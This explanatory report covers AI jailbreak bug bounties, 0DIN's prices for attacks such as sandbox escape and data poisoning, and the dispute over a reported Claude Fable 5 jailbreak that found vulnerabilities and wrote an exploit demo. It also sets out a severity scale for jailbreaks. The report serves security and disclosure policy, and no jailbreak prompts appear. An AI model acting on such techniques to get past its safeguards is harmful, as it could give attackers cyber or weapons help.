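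Anthropic opened another channel in summer 2026, when it returned Claude Fable 5 to public use. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it invited security researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne. Neither that announcement nor Anthropic's later post about the model's safeguards mentions a reward. Anthropic stated the top reward when it announced its 2024 and May 2025 bounties, so the Fable 5 program is probably unpaid, although its terms on HackerOne could provide for payment. The program is broader than the paid ones because it covers a model already in public use and does not require jailbreaks to be universal. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock.

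### Buyers other than the developer

A researcher whose jailbreak does not meet a developer's conditions can try to sell it to somebody else. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a bounty called 0DIN that buys flaws in other companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* has the following prices:

| Finding | Price |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of a model's weights and architecture | $15,000 |
| Harmful or misleading content inserted into a model's data | $5,000 |
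| Escape from the sandbox where a model runs code | $2,500 |
| Guardrail jailbreak | $500–$1,000 |
| Extraction of a model's hidden instructions | $100 |

0DIN does not require a guardrail jailbreak to be universal. It lists dozens of models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of Gemini, so it will pay for some jailbreaks that Google will not. It excludes some easy or minor cases. For Claude models it rejects jailbreaks about illicit substances, and for some other companies' models it also rejects copyright violations. It marks the extraction of hidden instructions as not applicable for every model on its list, so it may rarely pay the $100 price.

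Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs prize contests on a platform called Arena. It relaunched Arena on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The headline contest, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, is for indirect prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

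Testers are also becoming harder to find, apparently because the work has shifted from chatbots to agents. Arena's first contest, in September 2024, was mostly about chatbots. Participants could usually jailbreak even the better-defended models within about a day, and the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents take much more technical skill, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. Gray Swan has responded with beginner challenges and training certificates. It also invites top performers to join its paid or private testing, some of which involves models without guardrails and requires a nondisclosure agreement.

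### What the prices show

OpenAI widened the gap between its rewards for jailbreaks and for security flaws when it increased its bounties in November 2026. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security findings more than quadrupled on average, as Pogorelec reported, and an exceptional critical finding can now earn $172,000 with bonuses. That is more than three times the $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak and at least 172 times 0DIN's price for a guardrail jailbreak.

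The gap shows that OpenAI will pay more to learn of its worst security flaws than of a jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards, but not that it thinks the security flaws are more harmful. Part of the $172,000 rewards a clear report and the researcher's record with the program, which don't affect how dangerous the flaw is. Before bonuses, a critical flaw that is not exceptional earns at most $30,000, less than the jailbreak prize.

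The odds of being paid also differ. A security researcher who misses a critical flaw may still earn something for a lesser one, whereas someone whose jailbreak gets answers to only four of five biology questions depends on OpenAI's discretion for a smaller award. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four people who completed its February demo, after adding prizes for two who had not qualified under the original terms. That averages about $15 for each hour spent by all participants, nearly all of whom received nothing.

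0DIN's prices are a better guide to how one buyer ranks different flaws, because the same organisation set them all. Its price for stolen weights is at least 15 times its price for a jailbreak. That seems reasonable, because someone who has the weights can run the model without a classifier and the developer cannot take them back, whereas the developer may be able to block a jailbreak. But 0DIN's jailbreak price is for an ordinary bypass, so we can infer little from it about the value of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, which is rarer and potentially far more dangerous.

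### Short windows, selected testers and secrecy

The Effective Altruism Forum post calls the existing programs too narrow in scope and ambition. It notes that Anthropic's May 2025 bounty was open for only about a week and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 campaign for about three months. Anthropic ran a short test because it wanted to find weaknesses before releasing the safeguards, but attackers keep working after a release. OpenAI has partly answered the criticism by making its program permanent.

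Anthropic says it limits entry so it can give participants timely feedback. In 2024 it said it planned to open the program more widely, but the program was still invitation-only two years later. The post suggests a test environment where newcomers could prove themselves, with a language model grading their attempts. Anthropic's February demo is some evidence that this could work. The company estimated that rerunning the grading with an improved grader would have changed only 0.26% of results, although the original grader refused to assess about a tenth of the submissions for one question.

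The bounties focus on biological and other mass-casualty weapons because of what the developers are testing. Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to block a few specific harms, so a bounty for anything else would mostly produce jailbreaks the classifiers were never meant to stop. The post argues that developers should at least also pay for jailbreaks that substantially help with cyberattacks. This argument is stronger now that Anthropic has classifiers for cyber misuse and asks researchers to attack them, apparently without payment.

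Anthropic's bounty is one of several ways it looks for jailbreaks. Its description of its safeguards also lists more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks after the fact, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets. These can catch attacks that fall outside a bounty's questions, but only after somebody has used or shared them.

Secrecy is the hardest of these limits to justify in full. In its 2025 campaigns, OpenAI put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement. It gave no reason in its announcements. Publishing a working jailbreak together with instructions for a biological weapon would be dangerous, but the agreement covers even the fact that a jailbreak exists. The post proposes that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports with the dangerous details removed. Anthropic did something close to this after its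 February demo, when it named the winners and gave the number of people who passed each question.

The secrecy may also put users of other models at risk. If a participant in OpenAI's 2025 campaigns found that a winning prompt also worked on a competitor's model, they would, on a plain reading of the terms, need OpenAI's permission to warn that competitor. In its security bounty, by contrast, Anthropic lets researchers disclose a flaw publicly once it has agreed to the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

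## How serious a jailbreak is: the Claude Fable 5 dispute and severity scoring

The paid programs set a threshold for extreme jailbreaks but do not rank those below it. In June 2026 the US government restricted two commercial models over a jailbreak, and Anthropic, the government and outside experts disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic then proposed a scale for scoring the severity of jailbreaks.

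### From release to recall

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work under the Project Glasswing program. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity and other risky subjects. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. More than 1,000 hours of testing, including an outside bug bounty, had produced no universal jailbreak.

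Testers had still found less serious jailbreaks. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Mozilla's bounty program, 0DIN, tried jailbreaks it already knew about. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Those numbers suggest a large improvement, but a count gives a trivial jailbreak the same weight as a dangerous one.

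Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its restrictions and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak. The company said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It also said that coaxing the model past a refusal does not disable the separate classifiers.

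Anthropic's spokesperson used a narrow definition, under which a true jailbreak must give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. Because this definition includes severity, a developer that uses it can respond to a report by saying the finding isn't a jailbreak, when it would be more useful to call it a minor one.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that put both models under export controls. Foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, could no longer use them without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department acted after another company claimed a jailbreak and Anthropic declined to pause the release. The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had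 got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The dispute over the Amazon report

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the report and found that several less capable ones could also identify them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

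Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped create some of the first large bug bounties, to review the report. She said in an Atlantic article, quoted by Willison (2026), that the company was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws, plus new code they had deliberately planted flaws in. She considered the model's behaviour part of defenders' daily work of finding, fixing and testing bugs, not a bypass of the safeguards.

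Her description of the test material supports Anthropic's position. A model may have learned about known flaws during training, so finding them is weak evidence of a new ability. Planted flaws are a better test, but they are only as hard to find as the researchers made them.

The administration described a far more serious jailbreak. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, citing officials, reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. In a June article for Fortune, Kahn (2026) noted that Mythos can find several vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own, and that the jailbreak Moussouris described did not unlock this ability.

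In his letter, Lutnick expressed a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

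Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the clearest on-the-record explanation in July. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked who had done the analysis, he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious hole, but the government does not appear to have published any assessment of what this hole let through. In his statement on lifting the controls, Lutnick said only that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

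The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic and Moussouris, but it is thin. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at finding flaws, but by her account her colleagues had not seen the report either. Their letter is good evidence of what AI models in general can do, but not of what Amazon found. Anthropic's comparison covered only the flaws in the report, which may not be the hardest that the same technique could have uncovered.

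The two sides also disagreed about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that the company brushed off the government's initial concerns. A source close to Anthropic said officials gave no details and asked it to withdraw the model within 90 minutes. That demand might be reasonable if a jailbreak exposed Mythos's full abilities, but it would be absurd if the jailbreak only let users find bugs that a smaller model can find. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some export restrictions may be justified, told CyberScoop that such restrictions need "clear rules and consistent standards".

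### The retrained classifier and its cost

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company said that when the technique does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The first claim looks too strong for this technique, although the 99% figure does not measure how the classifier handles a different request for the same help. The second claim was right, since Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so outsiders cannot judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

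Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as writing exploits, low-risk dual uses, and benign uses such as debugging. It puts finding a vulnerability in the low-risk group if other models can already find it, and in the high-risk group if they cannot. The classifiers block many low-risk requests, and some benign ones, to reduce the chance that a dangerous one gets through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and says the Amazon technique unlocked requests within that margin but not the dangerous ones the margin is meant to stop.

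If that is right, the new classifier protects very little, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests it blocks, and in Anthropic's own tests Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. The classifier makes more sense as a precaution, in case the technique also works on harder flaws, or as one of the concessions made to get the controls lifted.

A later outside test suggests that Fable 5's safeguards were strong by industry standards. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break, while the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts.

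### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Anthropic outlined a scoring system when it announced Fable 5's return, and said it was drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Within days it published a fuller draft, which SecurityBrief UK covered on 3 July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

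An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
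| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain is scored first, up to a maximum of 4. If the score is zero, the process ends and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. The score also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists many supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which are real, the score is lower because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

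Ease of weaponization depends on how skilled an attacker must be with language models, while capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers. A jailbreak could give experienced hackers a great deal of help and still score low on ease of weaponization because only a few people can make it work.

If capability gain is above zero, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional severity level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it: the output is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; there is no quick fix; or combining the jailbreak with other known ones makes the overall risk much worse. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary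 defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

Because the scores are added, high marks on the other three axes can make up for a small capability gain, but a technique with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. The most important judgement in the system is therefore whether a technique adds any capability at all. The Amazon technique would score zero for capability gain on Anthropic's evidence, and so would be rated CJS-0. If the administration was right that the workaround opened Mythos's full abilities, capability gain would score at or near the top. With the scale, both sides would have seen which fact they disagreed about, but someone would still have had to establish it.

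### Log4Shell and the comparison with CVSS

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in Log4j, which is software that many Java applications use. The flaw became public in December 2021. In two of Anthropic's hypothetical cases, a model jailbroken at that time discovers the flaw when no other tool or model can. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak rates as severe. In another case, a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates only CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing.

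Log4Shell received the maximum score of 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), according to *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025). CVSS is the standard measure for ordinary software flaws, with scores from 0.0 to 10.0 and ratings from low to critical. Its base metrics cover how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) explains that these metrics do not change over time. Separate temporal metrics account for changes such as a new patch or a published exploit.

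The CVSS score of 10.0 and the CJS score of zero are consistent because CVSS rates the flaw in Log4j, while CJS rates a way of getting an AI model to find that flaw. An unpatched server is as exposed to Log4Shell as it ever was, but the jailbreak no longer matters because an attacker can find that server without it.

This difference also explains why a bounty program cannot simply apply CVSS to jailbreaks. CVSS measures damage to the affected system, but a jailbreak usually doesn't damage the model, and any harm happens elsewhere. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* argues that CVSS is still the right tool for many AI security findings but not for AI safety. For example, CVSS would work reasonably well for scoring an agent's leak of a user's email.

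CJS combines its four axis scores into one level, which mixes how bad a jailbreak is with how likely attackers are to use it, a weakness CVSS partly avoids. A severe technique that one trusted researcher keeps secret could get the same total as a modest one that is widely shared online, although the first calls for a careful fix and the second for a fast one. The security industry has separate tools for these questions. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses two of them alongside Anthropic's proposal: EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which helps an organisation decide how urgently to act. Publishing the axis scores next to the CJS level would remove much of the ambiguity.

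### Objections to the scale

The draft covers only cyber harms, while developers pay their largest jailbreak bounties for biology. The four axes could probably be adapted to biology. The draft gives points for breadth because a cyber attacker often benefits from a technique that works on many targets. But one complete set of instructions for a biological weapon could be catastrophic even if the jailbreak worked for nothing else. An assessor could raise the level in such a case, but a well-designed scale for biology would not need an exception for the worst outcome.

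The moving baseline is harder to deal with. It reflects real risk but makes scores unstable. Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available when it assesses a jailbreak, so a report that sits in a queue for three months could lose value because a competitor released a better model. A bounty program would be fairer if it measured gain against the tools available on the day the researcher submitted the report.

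Including other AI models in the baseline creates a further problem, as FAR.AI's results illustrate. If anyone can jailbreak one company's model for under $300, a jailbreak of a better-protected model with similar abilities adds little to what attackers can already do. Its score would fall because of the first company's poor safeguards. Each developer could truthfully say that jailbreaks of its own model were minor, even while attackers had several models they could jailbreak. A scale for the whole industry would have to separate capabilities that attackers can get only by jailbreaking another model from those that any user can get without a jailbreak.

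The third objection is that Anthropic wrote the scale just after a dispute in which the scale would have supported it. Anthropic had spent three weeks arguing that the capability gain was zero, and under the scale, scoring stops when the gain is zero. Still, Anthropic didn't invent this test, since Google had already excluded harms that other tools make possible in its 2023 criteria. The ban on lowering a score also limits a developer's ability to argue for a lower score afterwards, but it doesn't limit the developer's discretion when it first scores the axes. There is some evidence that this discretion matters. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers dispute the severity of even FAR.AI's findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

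The government would not automatically be a neutral judge either. Its relations with Anthropic had broken down earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Four days before Anthropic outlined its scale, CNAS published four axes for assessments it wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to make. Three resemble Anthropic's: how universal the jailbreak is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth, depth, separates a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that lasts through a long agentic task. CNAS's version covers every kind of harm but has no formula for combining the axes. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cited a Financial Times report that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic way to approve models,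 with a central role for CAISI and the NSA.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still called the CJS scale an early draft. The main development since July has come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum's backing makes it harder to dismiss severity scoring as one company's defence of its own product. But the Frontier Model Forum represents the companies whose models would be scored, whereas CVSS belongs to an independent non-profit, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams.
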